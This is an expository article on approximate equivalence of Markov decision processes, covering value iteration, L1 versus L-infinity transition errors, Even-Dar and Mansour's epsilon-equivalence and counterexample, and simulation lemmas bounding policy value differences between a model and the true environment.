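# Approximate equivalence of Markov decision processes: how close two environments must be for a policy to transfer

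## Markov decision processes and the problem of a slightly wrong model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts one step at a time in an environment whose responses are partly random. MDPs came from operations research in the 1950s and are now the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. People who use an MDP to choose actions rarely have an exact model of the environment. They plan with an approximation or train in a simulator, then use the resulting behaviour somewhere else. Whether this works depends on how close the two environments are. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (2003), Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour defined this closeness and proved what it guarantees about behaviour carried from one environment to the other.

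### States, actions and policies

An MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), rewards r(s,a) and a discount factor γ. The state describes the agent's current situation. In one example from *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the state is the position of a self-driving vehicle and the action is a direction of movement. In another, the state is a patient's health and the action is a choice of medication. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives the reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, without loss of generality, since any bounded rewards can be rescaled to this range.

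"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it looks, because the modeller decides what the state includes. If a machine fails more often as it ages, for example, the state can include its age.

A policy π gives, for each state s, the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a. A deterministic policy puts all the probability in each state on one action. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning* that there is a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy, including those that use everything the agent has seen so far.

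### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

In words: start in s, follow π for ever, multiply the reward at step t by γ to the power t, add everything up, and average over the randomness in both the environment and the policy. Since γ is below 1, the sum stays finite. If no reward exceeds R_max, no value exceeds

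V_max = R_max (1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1−γ),

which is simply 1/(1−γ) when R_max is 1. With γ = 0.99, then, the largest possible value is 100.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the definition with a traveller on a grid who earns a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. If the policy takes d steps to reach the goal from a state, the value of that state is γ^d. The best policy therefore takes the shortest path, although the reward itself does not depend on speed.

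The action-value Q^π(s,a) is the expected total when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. We can use it to compare actions in a state while holding later behaviour fixed.

The number 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon, and it is a rough count of the steps that matter. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps, and the first 100 steps carry about 63 percent of the total weight. Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Discounted MDP*, treats the horizon as random. Suppose that rewards count in full, but the process ends with probability 1−γ after every step. The expected total reward is then the discounted value, and the process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This interpretation makes the example below easier to follow.

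### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Nobody needs to add up infinitely many terms to find a value. Split off the first reward, and what remains is γ times the same kind of sum, started from the next state. For a fixed policy this gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ].

The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, so anyone who knows P and r can solve the system for the values.

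The best achievable value, V⋆, satisfies a similar equation in which the agent picks the best action instead of following a given rule:

V⋆(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′) ].

Any policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal. The maximum makes the equations nonlinear, and the usual method for solving them is value iteration. It starts with any guess V₀, substitutes it into the right-hand side to get a new guess V₁, and repeats. Replacing the maximum with the average over a fixed policy's actions gives a version that computes V^π.

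The method works because each round multiplies the error by at most γ. If two guesses differ by at most D in every state, then after one round they differ by at most γD, because averaging over next states and taking a maximum over actions cannot enlarge the difference, and the discount multiplies it by γ. One of the guesses can be V⋆, which the update leaves unchanged, so after k rounds the error is at most γ^k times its initial value. With γ = 0.99 and an initial error of 100, about 460 rounds bring the error down to 1. Chen and colleagues point out that this count grows with the effective horizon but does not depend on the number of states. Each round does take longer when there are more states.

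Even-Dar and Mansour also use a bound on the error of value iteration. If one round changes no state's value by more than ε, the values before that round were already within ε/(1−γ) of the values the iteration converges to. The next round can change any value by at most γε, the one after by at most γ²ε, and the bounds for all the rounds sum to ε/(1−γ). A small one-step discrepancy can therefore produce a discrepancy up to 1/(1−γ) times larger in the value, and most of the theory of wrong models consists of working out the one-step discrepancy.

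### How far apart two distributions are

Let M be the true environment, where the policy will run, and M̂ the model used to plan or train it. For now, the two have the same states and actions and differ only in their rewards and transition probabilities. Rewards are numbers, so they are easy to compare. Transition probabilities are distributions over next states, and there is more than one sensible way to measure how much two distributions differ.

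Suppose that an action leads to one of four states, with these probabilities:

| Next state | True probability | Model's probability | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The L∞ distance is the largest absolute difference, here 0.1. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.4. Total variation is half the L1 distance, here 0.2, and is the most by which the two distributions can differ on the probability of any event. The event "C or D" attains this maximum, with true probability 0.3 and model probability 0.5. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prefer to think in terms of overlap, which is the sum of the smaller probability in each row. Here the overlap is 0.8, or 1 minus the total variation, so the model has put a fifth of the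 probability in the wrong place.

Two numbers summarise a model's error. The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between a true reward and the model's, over all states and actions. The transition error ε_T is the largest L1 distance between a true next-state distribution and the model's, also over all states and actions.

### A machine that can fail

A machine earns 1 per step while it works. In the model it never fails, but the real machine fails with probability δ at each step, after which it stays broken and earns nothing. This pair of environments simplifies one that Lobel and Parr built to find out how bad the effect of a model error can be.

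In the model the working machine has value V̂ = 1 + γV̂, so

V̂ = 1/(1−γ).

In truth it earns 1 now and is still working at the next step with probability 1−δ, so V = 1 + γ(1−δ)V, and

V = 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the model's value is 100 and the true value is about 50.3, roughly half as much. The model's rewards are exactly right for both working and broken machines (ε_R = 0), so the whole error comes from one transition distribution, which is off by 0.01 in L∞ distance and in total variation, or 0.02 in L1.

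Reading the discount as a chance of stopping explains why. In the model, the income ends only when the process does, which happens with probability 0.01 per step. In the true environment, the machine can also break with the same probability, so the income lasts about half as long. At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps and the process will probably end before the machine breaks, so the same δ lowers the value only from 10 to about 9.2. At γ = 0.99, a failure rate of 0.001 would lower the value from 100 to about 91. The effect of a transition error therefore depends on its size relative to 1−γ, and calling a model "99 percent accurate" is not enough to show that the error is small.

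### Two questions about a wrong model

So far the machine's owner has had nothing to decide, so the model's error about earnings could not lead to a worse choice. Suppose the owner now chooses once, at the start, between running the machine and signing a contract that pays 0.6 per step forever. The contract is worth 60 in both environments. The machine is worth 100 according to the model, so an owner who trusts the model runs the machine, earns 50.3 on average, and loses about 9.7 compared with the contract. If the contract paid 0.4 per step, it would be worth 40, and running the machine would be the right decision in both environments. The owner would then lose nothing by trusting the model, even though it would still overstate the machine's value by 49.7.

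These are separate quantities, and Lobel and Parr keep them apart. The value difference compares one policy across two environments:

|V^π(s) in M − V^π(s) in M̂|.

The policy loss compares two policies in one environment, the true one:

V^π⋆(s) in M − V^π̂(s) in M,

where π⋆ is the best policy for M and π̂ is the best policy for M̂. Someone who wants to know whether a given policy will earn enough, or fail too often, needs the value difference to be small. This is the position of a hospital that has records from one treatment rule and wants to predict the results of another before trying it. Someone who only wants good behaviour cares about policy loss, and can live with a model whose predicted values are far off as long as it ranks the options correctly. The two are easy to run together because the standard way of bounding policy loss goes through the value difference.

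### Where wrong models come from

Finite data is the most familiar source of model error. The obvious way to estimate P(s′|s,a) is to try action a in state s repeatedly and count how often s′ follows. Suppose the machine's owner correctly records 100 independent steps of a working machine with a true failure rate of 0.01. With probability about 0.37, the record contains no failures, and the estimated model is the one in which the machine never fails. With about the same probability, it contains one failure, and the estimate is correct. With probability 0.18, it contains two, and the estimated value drops to about 34.

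A model can be useful without an accurate estimate of every transition probability. For a fixed policy in an MDP with S states, there are about S² transition probabilities to estimate, but Chen and colleagues show that, for a given accuracy and horizon, the number of samples needed to estimate the policy's value grows only roughly in proportion to S. The values computed from the estimated probabilities can be accurate even when the estimates are poor as a whole, because errors in individual probabilities partly cancel when values are averaged over them.

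Other models are wrong on purpose, since a modeller may round a continuous quantity to a grid, or merge states that seem alike, to make a problem small enough to solve. Simulators for driving, robotics and games also simplify. The theory often assumes that a "simulator" draws next states from the true probabilities. Chen and colleagues call this an idealisation, and a simulator written for a real robot will generally not match those probabilities exactly. The discounted MDP also assumes that P and r never change, so a model that was exact when fitted becomes wrong once the machine wears or the traffic shifts, unless the state records whatever is changing.

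Even-Dar and Mansour wanted to simplify MDPs deliberately. They start with an MDP written out in full as a table and look for one with fewer states that resembles it. A smaller model saves computation, and they hoped it would also be easier for people to understand and would generalise better. Their main requirement was that a good policy for the small model should translate back into a good policy for the large one, and they defined ε-equivalence as a resemblance strong enough to ensure this. Because they have both models in full, they know the errors between them exactly, which someone estimating a model from data does not.

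## Exact and approximate equivalence, and why transition errors must be summed

Even-Dar and Mansour's ε-equivalence relaxes an older notion of equivalence, under which rewards and probabilities must match exactly. The exact version is easier to understand, but any small mismatch breaks it, so several groups of researchers looked for a looser one.

### Groups of states that behave alike

When the states of an MDP are partitioned into groups, a group B is stable with respect to a group C if, for each action, every state in B has the same total probability of moving into C. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) call a partition homogeneous if every group is stable with respect to every group, including itself, and the states within each group earn the same rewards. Future rewards then do not depend on which state in a group the process is in. Dean and Givan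 use such a partition to construct a reduced MDP with one state per group, which has the rewards and group-to-group probabilities that the group's members share.

Take a machine with two working states, W1 and W2, which earn 1 per step, and two broken states, B1 and B2, which earn nothing. W1 and W2 could be two speed settings, and B1 and B2 two kinds of fault. There is only one action, and the machine moves between states with these probabilities:

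| From | to W1 | to W2 | to B1 | to B2 | to any working state | to any broken state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| W2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Compared state by state, the rows for W1 and W2 have an L1 distance of 1.16 out of a possible 2. But both rows put a total probability of 0.9 on the working states and 0.1 on the broken ones, and the rows for B1 and B2 both put 0.2 on the working states and 0.8 on the broken ones. The four states can therefore be merged into two, Working and Broken. At γ = 0.9, Working has a value of about 7.57 and Broken about 4.86, and each value is exactly that of the original states in the group.

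Value iteration shows why solving the reduced MDP is enough to solve the original. It starts with the value 0 everywhere, so the members of each group have equal values. One round gives each member the same reward plus a discounted average of next-state values. Since values are equal within groups, this average depends only on the probabilities of reaching each group, which the members share. Their values therefore stay equal after this round and every later one. With several actions, each action also has the same value in every member of a group, so the same actions are best for all of them. The induced policy takes, in each original state, the action that the reduced MDP's solution takes in that state's group. It is therefore optimal in the original MDP.

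Grouping equivalent states can greatly reduce their number. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) describes a grid ten squares high and four wide, where the agent moves up, left or right and earns a reward for reaching the top row. The column makes no difference, so each row forms one group and the 40 states shrink to 10. A grid of the same height but a thousand squares wide would also shrink to 10 states.

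Two MDPs are equivalent if they reduce to the same smallest MDP, apart from the names of the states. This test works because every MDP has only one smallest exact reduction, as Even-Dar and Mansour note. The relation between states in the same group is also called bisimulation, a term from the theory of concurrent programs.

### How little it takes to destroy exact equivalence

Suppose W2's probability of moving to B2 rises from 0.08 to 0.0801, and its probability of staying in W2 falls from 0.9 to 0.8999. W1 and W2 no longer have the same probability of breaking down, so they cannot share a group. B1 and B2 must then be separated too, because B1 always recovers into W1 and B2 mostly into W2. Changing two entries by 0.0001 each undoes the whole reduction, leaving all four states. But the values hardly change. At γ = 0.9, one round of value iteration from the old values moves no value by more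 than about 0.00024, so no value shifts by more than about 0.0024 in total.

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) gives a four-state example in which a reward determines which states are equivalent. If no state earns a reward, all four are equivalent and merge into one. If one state, v, earns any positive reward, it is not equivalent to any of the others, and two of those, s and t, can be merged only if their probabilities of moving to v are exactly equal. Ferns and colleagues argue that merging s and t would be safe when the reward is tiny and the probabilities are nearly equal, but the exact definition does not allow it.

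Two states will almost never match exactly in a model estimated from data. If two working states both have a true failure probability of 0.1, and someone records 100 steps from each, the failure counts will match only about one time in ten. Many environments contain no equivalent states even when the model is known perfectly. Abel and colleagues generated MDPs with 100 states and three actions, where each action leads to one of two randomly chosen states. Equivalent states always have the same optimal action-values, and no two states in these MDPs did, so an exact reduction would have removed nothing.

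### The same best policy without equivalence

Exact equivalence is also stricter than necessary if the goal is only to choose the best policy. Halving every reward in an MDP halves every policy's value, so the best policy stays the best, but the two MDPs are not equivalent unless all the rewards were zero. Similarly, for the owner who could sign a contract paying 0.4 per step, the model overstated the machine's value but still led to the right choice.

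Two states that share a best action cannot always be grouped without losing optimality. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, compares five ways of grouping states. The strictest preserves the whole one-step model, as exact equivalence does, and the loosest preserves only the best action. Planning in the reduced model can produce a policy that is suboptimal in the original under the loosest grouping, but not under the other four, one of which preserves only the best action and its value.

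Two states having the same best action is not enough to justify merging them. Let γ be 0.9. In state X, action a earns 0 and leads to state Y, while b earns 0.89 and ends the process. In Y both actions end the process, a with a reward of 1 and b with 0.99. Action a is best in both states, by 0.9 to 0.89 in X and by 1 to 0.99 in Y. Now merge X and Y, giving each equal weight. In the merged state, a earns 0.5 on average and has an even chance of returning there, so choosing a every time is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.91. Choosing b is worth 0.94, so b is best in the merged model even though it is wrong in both original states. The error arises because an agent that takes a in X and again in Y is certain to earn 1 on the second step, but after averaging it has only an even chance of doing so. Choosing b loses only 0.01 in either original state.

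### Allowing a tolerance

Dean, Givan and Leach (1997) introduced the first relaxed version for MDPs in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*. They defined an ε-homogeneous partition, where ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Any two states in the same group may differ by up to ε in reward and, for each action and each destination group, by up to ε in the probability of moving there. Setting ε to 0 gives the exact definition.

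When ε is above 0, the members of a group no longer share one set of probabilities, so it is less obvious what the reduced model should contain. Dean and colleagues recorded an interval for each group-to-group probability, from the lowest among the members to the highest. They called the result a bounded-parameter MDP, which represents a family of ordinary MDPs. They computed lower and upper bounds on the values across the family, and a policy that achieves at least the lower bound.

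Even-Dar and Mansour wanted a single ordinary MDP as the reduced model, so they compared each state with a representative. They measured the distance between distributions with the L_k norm, leaving the choice of k open. This norm is the k-th root of the sum of the absolute differences, each raised to the power k. With k = 1 it gives the L1 distance, and as k grows it approaches the L∞ distance.

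Their Definition 3 covers one MDP and a reduced version of it. Let M have states S, transition probabilities P and rewards R, and let M₁ have states S₁, transition probabilities P₁, rewards R₁ and the same actions. M₁ is an ε-homogeneous partition of M, with respect to the L_k norm, if there is a mapping φ from S onto S₁ such that, for every state s in S and every action a,

( Σ_g | P(g|s,a) − P₁(g|φ(s),a) |^k )^(1/k) ≤ ε, and

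| R(s,a) − R₁(φ(s),a) | ≤ ε.

The sum runs over all states g of M₁, and P(g|s,a) is the probability that M moves from s to a state that φ maps to g. φ assigns each state to its group, and "onto" means that no group is empty.

The transition formula in the published paper omits the absolute values, but they are necessary. Without them, every MDP would satisfy the transition condition with every mapping when k = 1, because probabilities sum to 1 and the signed differences between two distributions therefore always sum to 0.

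Definition 2 compares two MDPs, M₁ and M₂, which may have different numbers of states. They are ε-equivalent, with respect to the L_k norm, if there is a third MDP M, with states S and the same actions, and there are mappings φ₁ from S₁ onto S and φ₂ from S₂ onto S, such that for i = 1 and i = 2, every state s in S_i and every action a,

( Σ_s′ | P_i(s′|s,a) − P(s′|φ_i(s),a) |^k )^(1/k) ≤ ε, and

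| R_i(s,a) − R(φ_i(s),a) | ≤ ε.

Here s′ runs over the states of M, and P_i(s′|s,a) is the total probability that M_i moves from s to any state that φ_i maps to s′. So M must be an ε-homogeneous partition of both M₁ and M₂. An MDP is ε-equivalent to each of its ε-homogeneous partitions, because the partition can serve as the common model.

The common model is useful when neither MDP is a simplification of the other. For example, one model of the machine might have two speeds and one kind of fault, while another has one speed and two kinds of fault. Both can map onto Working and Broken.

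### Equivalent processes can be 2ε apart

Since ε limits the distance from each MDP to the common model, the two MDPs can be more than ε apart. By the triangle inequality, the gap between a state of M₁ and a state of M₂ that map to the same common state is at most 2ε, so anyone using one MDP as a model of the other has to allow for an error of 2ε. For example, suppose that a machine fails with probability 0.10 per step in M₁ and 0.12 in M₂, and that everything else is the same. A common model with failure probability 0.11 differs from each MDP by 0.01 on failing and 0.01 on continuing, for an L1 error of 0.02. M₁ and M₂ are therefore 0.02-equivalent in L1, but the L1 distance between their own distributions is 0.04. Similarly, rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 are both within 0.1 of 0.5 but differ from each other by 0.2.

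For the same reason, ε-equivalence is not transitive. If a process M₃ has failure probability 0.14, then M₂ and M₃ are 0.02-equivalent through a common model with failure probability 0.13. But M₁ and M₃ are not 0.02-equivalent, because no failure probability lies within 0.01 of both 0.10 and 0.14, and the rewards of 1 and 0 rule out any other matching of the states.

A long enough chain of small differences can connect states that behave very differently. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in a Markov chain with labelled states and no rewards or actions. Across a row of states from s₀ to s_n, the probability of moving to a certain state x rises by 1/n from each state to the next. When n is large, neighbouring states are almost alike, but s₀ never moves to x and s_n always does. If we grouped each state with any similar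 neighbour, all of them would end up in one group. Even-Dar and Mansour's definition prevents this by requiring every member of a group to be within ε of the same representative.

Approximate equivalence allows several reasonable groupings of the same states. If an MDP has three working states with failure probabilities of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, a tolerance of 0.02 in L1 permits merging the first two or the last two, but not all three. Dean and colleagues give a similar case and note that either choice can turn out better, depending on how the other groups divide later. This makes a smallest approximate model harder to find than a smallest exact one (see "Finding a smaller model that is approximately equivalent").

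Spork and colleagues found, for a closely related definition, that two ε-equivalent processes can stop being ε-equivalent when one is replaced by its own exact reduction. In a version with coins, process M₁ picks one of two fair coins at random and tosses it, and process M₂ does the same with two coins that land heads with probability 0.49 and 0.51. Rewards differ between the start, the toss and the two outcomes, so a coin can only merge with another coin. M₁ and M₂ are 0.01-equivalent in L1 because both can be mapped to a common model whose coins have probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, with one coin of each process assigned to each coin of the model. Now reduce M₁ exactly, to a process with a single fair coin. Any common model can then have only one coin, and M₂ has to map both of its coins to it. No single coin is within 0.01 in L1 of both, so the processes are no longer 0.01-equivalent, even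 though the reduction did not change M₁'s behaviour. Small tolerances therefore do not simply add up along a chain of ε-equivalent MDPs, even when one of the steps is exact.

### A counterexample to the per-entry tolerance

Under Dean and colleagues' definition, ε limits the difference in probability for each destination group separately, which corresponds to the L∞ distance. Even-Dar and Mansour constructed an MDP for which ε can be as small as we like while the policy found in the reduced model is almost worthless in the original.

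Let n be 1/ε, rounded up, so a tolerance of 0.001 gives n = 1000. The process starts in state 1, which gives no reward and is the only state with a choice of actions. Action u leads to state 2, and action a leads to state 3. States 2 and 3 both give a reward of 1. From state 2 the process moves to one of n states, numbered 4 to n+3, each with probability 1/n. From state 3 it moves to one of n different states, numbered n+4 to 2n+3, again with probability 1/n each. Every successor of state 2 leads to state 2n+4, which gives a reward of R_max at every step forever. Every successor of state 3 leads to state 2n+5, which gives no reward forever.

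Each of the 2n states in between also gives a reward, which is 2εk for state k. Rewards here can therefore exceed 1, and the largest before the final state is a little over 4. R_max can be any larger number.

An agent that chooses u receives R_max from the fourth step onwards. Its value is at least

γ³R_max + γ⁴R_max + … = γ³V_max.

An agent that chooses action *a* earns 1 in state 3, at most a little over 4 in the next state, and nothing after that. If *n* is at least 6, its value is at most 6 for any discount factor.

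Merging states 2 and 3 while leaving the others unchanged satisfies the L∞ condition. The two states earn the same reward, and each possible successor has probability 1/n from one state and 0 from the other, so no transition probability differs by more than ε. In the reduced MDP, u and a both lead to the merged state, and both are optimal. A planner has no reason to prefer u, and the induced policy may well choose a. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 10, V_max is 1000, and an agent that chooses a earns at most 6 when it could have earned at least 970. Making ε smaller does not help, because n grows to match.

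The L1 distance between states 2 and 3 shows the problem immediately:

| Successors | Probability from state 2 | Probability from state 3 | Difference per entry | Number of entries | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to n+3 | 1/n | 0 | 1/n | n | 1 |
| n+4 to 2n+3 | 0 | 1/n | 1/n | n | 1 |

The total is 2, the largest possible L1 distance, because the two distributions do not overlap. The probability that the next state is one of 4 to n+3 is 1 from state 2 and 0 from state 3. Even a representative halfway between the two distributions would be at distance 1 from each, so under the L1 norm the two states cannot be merged for any ε below 1.

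The rewards of 2εk prevent the successors from being grouped together. Neighbouring successors differ by 2ε in reward, so the pairwise rule of Dean and colleagues does not let them share a group. If all the successors of state 2 earned the same reward, they would be equivalent and could form a single group. State 2 would then move to this group with probability 1 and state 3 with probability 0, and the per-entry tolerance would forbid merging states 2 and 3. The L∞ distance therefore depends on how finely the model divides the possible outcomes. Replacing one outcome with a thousand slightly different ones makes each entry a thousand times smaller, but the total probability of reaching them stays the same. The L1 distance in this example is 2 whether or not the successors are grouped.

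Transition errors must be summed because the value of a state depends on an average over all the next states. An error of 1/n in one probability changes this average by at most V_max/n, which is harmless when n is large. But n such errors, all shifting probability towards valuable states, can change it by V_max.

### What the counterexample corrects

The counterexample is consistent with the theorems that Dean and colleagues proved, which guarantee that the lower and upper value bounds are valid for any ε, but not that they are close together. In the example they are far apart. The reduced model gives each of the 2n successors a probability interval from 0 to 1/n. Each interval is very narrow, but together they allow one MDP that puts all the probability on the n states leading to R_max, and another that puts it all on the n states leading to nothing. The value of state 1 then has a lower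 bound of at most 6 and an upper bound of at least γ³V_max. A careful user would notice that these bounds are useless, but only after computing them.

The counterexample shows that when ε is a per-entry tolerance, a small ε does not guarantee that a good policy for the reduced model is good in the original. A small ε does guarantee this when it bounds the L1 distance, and "How much one policy's value can differ between two close environments" gives the guarantee. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, also moved from intervals to a single reduced model. They describe the bounds from interval models as very loose, because most of the MDPs in the family do not correspond to anything the reduction is meant to approximate. Their reduced model averages over the members of a group, and they too measure the transition error as a sum over destination groups.

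A per-entry tolerance can still be safe if it shrinks as the number of groups grows. If no entry is off by more than ε and there are G groups, then the L1 distance is at most Gε. To keep it below 0.02 with 1000 groups, the tolerance per entry has to be 0.00002. Abel and colleagues use a per-group tolerance like that of Dean and colleagues, and the number of states appears in their result for this reason. They prove that the best policy of the reduced model loses at most

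2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1−γ)³

in the original MDP, where |S| is the number of original states. In the proof, each destination group contributes its own error of up to ε, and the number of groups cannot exceed |S|. At γ = 0.95, the discount factor in their experiments, and with 100 states, ε has to be below about 0.000013 before this bound says anything at all, since no policy can lose more than V_max. Abel and colleagues describe Even-Dar and Mansour's guarantee as a result for the L∞ norm as well, but it is for L1, which is why it does not involve the number of states. The per-entry condition of Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, also becomes stricter as the number of states grows.

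The factor G is a worst case. If an action can lead to at most m groups from either of two states, then at most 2m entries can differ, and the L1 distance is at most 2mε however many groups there are. If a robot on a grid can reach only four squares in one step, a per-entry tolerance of 0.01 keeps the L1 distance to at most 0.08, even if the grid has a million squares. The per-entry tolerance is dangerous when an action can have very many outcomes, for example when a continuous quantity such as position or temperature is divided into fine steps.

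## How much one policy's value can differ between two close environments

Suppose the same policy runs in two environments with the same states and actions, where the rewards differ by at most ε_R and the next-state distributions by at most ε_T in L1 distance. A simulation lemma is any result that bounds the difference between the policy's values in the two environments. The lemmas below differ in how they measure the one-step error and how they add it up over time, and these choices greatly affect the bound. For example, at γ = 0.99, the value of a machine that fails with probability 0.01 per step is 49.75 lower than in a model that ignores failures. One of the bounds allows a difference of 200, although no value in this example can exceed 100.

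### A tolerance for each probability

Kearns and Singh proved the original simulation lemma in work published in 1998 and, in full, in 2002. They were studying how an agent can learn an unknown environment. Their algorithm, E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. Once the agent has tried every action in a state enough times, the algorithm treats that state as known and includes it in a model for planning. Kearns and Singh needed the lemma to determine how many tries are enough.

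Call M̂ an α-approximation of M if every reward and every single transition probability in M̂ is within α of the true one. Let N be the number of states, T a number of steps after which discounting makes all further rewards negligible, and G_max the most an agent can earn in T steps. The lemma states that if

α = O((ε/(N·T·G_max))²),

where O(…) means "up to a constant factor", then the value of every policy from every state differs by at most ε between the two environments. T has to be at least (1/(1−γ)) log(R_max/(ε(1−γ))), so it is the effective horizon times a logarithmic factor.

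The difficulty in the proof is that a small absolute error can be a large relative one. If a transition has a true probability of 0.0001 and the model gives it 0.0002, the model doubles the probability of every path that uses it once. Kearns and Singh therefore choose a threshold β and set aside all paths that use a transition with a true probability of β or less. There are at most N of these transitions out of any state, so the agent takes one with probability at most βN per step, and at most βNT over T steps. The paths set aside therefore contribute at most βNT·G_max to the value in M. In M̂ the same transitions have probability at most α + β, so the paths contribute at most (α + β)NT·G_max.

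On the remaining paths every transition has a probability above β, so an error of α is a relative error of at most α/β. The probability of a path is a product of T transition probabilities, so the model's value for it is correct to within a factor of (1 ± α/β)^T. Raising β reduces the relative error but increases the value set aside. Kearns and Singh choose β = √α, which gives a relative error of at most √α per step and sets aside at most 3√α·NT·G_max of value. For this loss to be small compared with ε, √α has to be of order ε/(NT·G_max), which is why the condition contains a square.

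A frequency counted over m visits is typically off by about 1/√m, so the number of visits has to grow with the fourth power of NT·G_max/ε. Kearns and Singh needed only polynomial growth, so the lemma is good enough for their purpose, but it is a poor guide to how accurate a model has to be. For the two-state machine at γ = 0.99, α has to be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ to guarantee a value difference below 10 with the constants in the proof. The exact bound below shows that an unmodelled failure probability of 0.001 is already small enough.

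### Adding up L1 errors

The bound no longer depends on the number of states when the tolerance applies to the L1 distance between next-state distributions. Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003) needed this in *Exploration in Metric State Spaces* because they wanted an agent to explore very large or continuous spaces, such as a maze in which it can stand at any point. The original lemma gives no useful bound when there are infinitely many states. They assumed that every reward differs by at most α between the two environments, and every next-state distribution by at most α in L1 distance. They proved that the average reward over T steps then changes by at most α(T+1). Their proof compares the probabilities of whole paths. Each step adds at most α to the L1 distance between the two distributions over paths, so after T steps the distance is at most αT, and the reward errors add another α.

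For discounted rewards, the bound follows from the Bellman equation in a few lines. Fix a policy, and let r(s) and P(s′|s) be its expected reward and next-state probabilities in the true environment, with r̂ and P̂ for the model. If the policy randomises, these are averages over its actions, and averaging cannot push the errors above ε_R and ε_T. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

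V(s) − V̂(s) = r(s) − r̂(s) + γ [ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′) − Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′) ].

Now add and subtract Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′) inside the brackets:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [ r(s) − r̂(s) ] + γ Σ [ P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s) ] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [ V(s′) − V̂(s′) ].

The reward term is at most ε_R. If D is the largest value difference in any state, the last term is at most γD, because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest one. That leaves the middle term, the effect of sending the process to the wrong next states. All values lie between 0 and V_max. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so we can subtract the same constant from every V(s′) without changing the sum. Subtracting V_max/2 leaves numbers between −V_max/2 and V_max/2, and the sum is therefore at most ε_T·V_max/2. Since all this holds in every state,

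D ≤ ε_R + γ ε_T V_max/2 + γD.

Solving for D, with V_max = 1/(1−γ), gives the standard simulation lemma:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ ε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

Papers still use it in this form. For example, *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it with V_max written out. The reward term has one factor of the horizon and the transition term has two. A reward error changes the value by up to ε_R at each step. A transition error can also occur at every step, but it can change the value of everything that follows by up to V_max, which itself grows with the horizon.

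If the process runs for exactly H steps without discounting, a wrong transition can only affect the steps that remain. With k steps left after the current one, the next state's value lies between 0 and k, and the transition error adds at most ε_T·k/2. Summing over all steps gives the finite-horizon form that Lobel and Parr derive:

ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H−1)/4.

Doubling a long horizon roughly quadruples the second term. The bound of Kakade and colleagues on the average becomes αT(T+1) for the total, which is about four times as much when T is large. One factor of two arises because they don't subtract the midpoint. The other arises because they apply the error accumulated over the entire path to every reward, including error from after the reward.

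### When the model has fewer states

Even-Dar and Mansour needed a lemma that compares an MDP with a smaller one. Their Lemma 3 concerns an MDP M and a reduced model M₁ that is an ε-homogeneous partition of M in the L1 norm. Take any policy π for M₁ and let the induced policy act in M. For every state s of M, the value of the induced policy in s and the value of π in the group φ(s) differ by at most

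ε V_max/(1−γ).

The proof uses value iteration for the induced policy in M, starting from V₀(s), the value that M₁ assigns to the group of s. The total change over all rounds is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest change in the first round, so it is enough to show that the first round changes no value by more than εV_max.

Even-Dar and Mansour state this one-step claim without working it out. For an action a that the policy takes in s, the change is

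[ R(s,a) − R₁(φ(s),a) ] + γ Σ_g [ P(g|s,a) − P₁(g|φ(s),a) ] V₀(g).

The sum runs over groups because all members of a group have the same guess. The first bracket is at most ε and the sum is at most εV_max, so one round changes a value by at most ε + γεV_max. This is at most εV_max if 1 ≤ (1−γ)V_max, that is, if R_max ≥ 1, with equality when R_max = 1.

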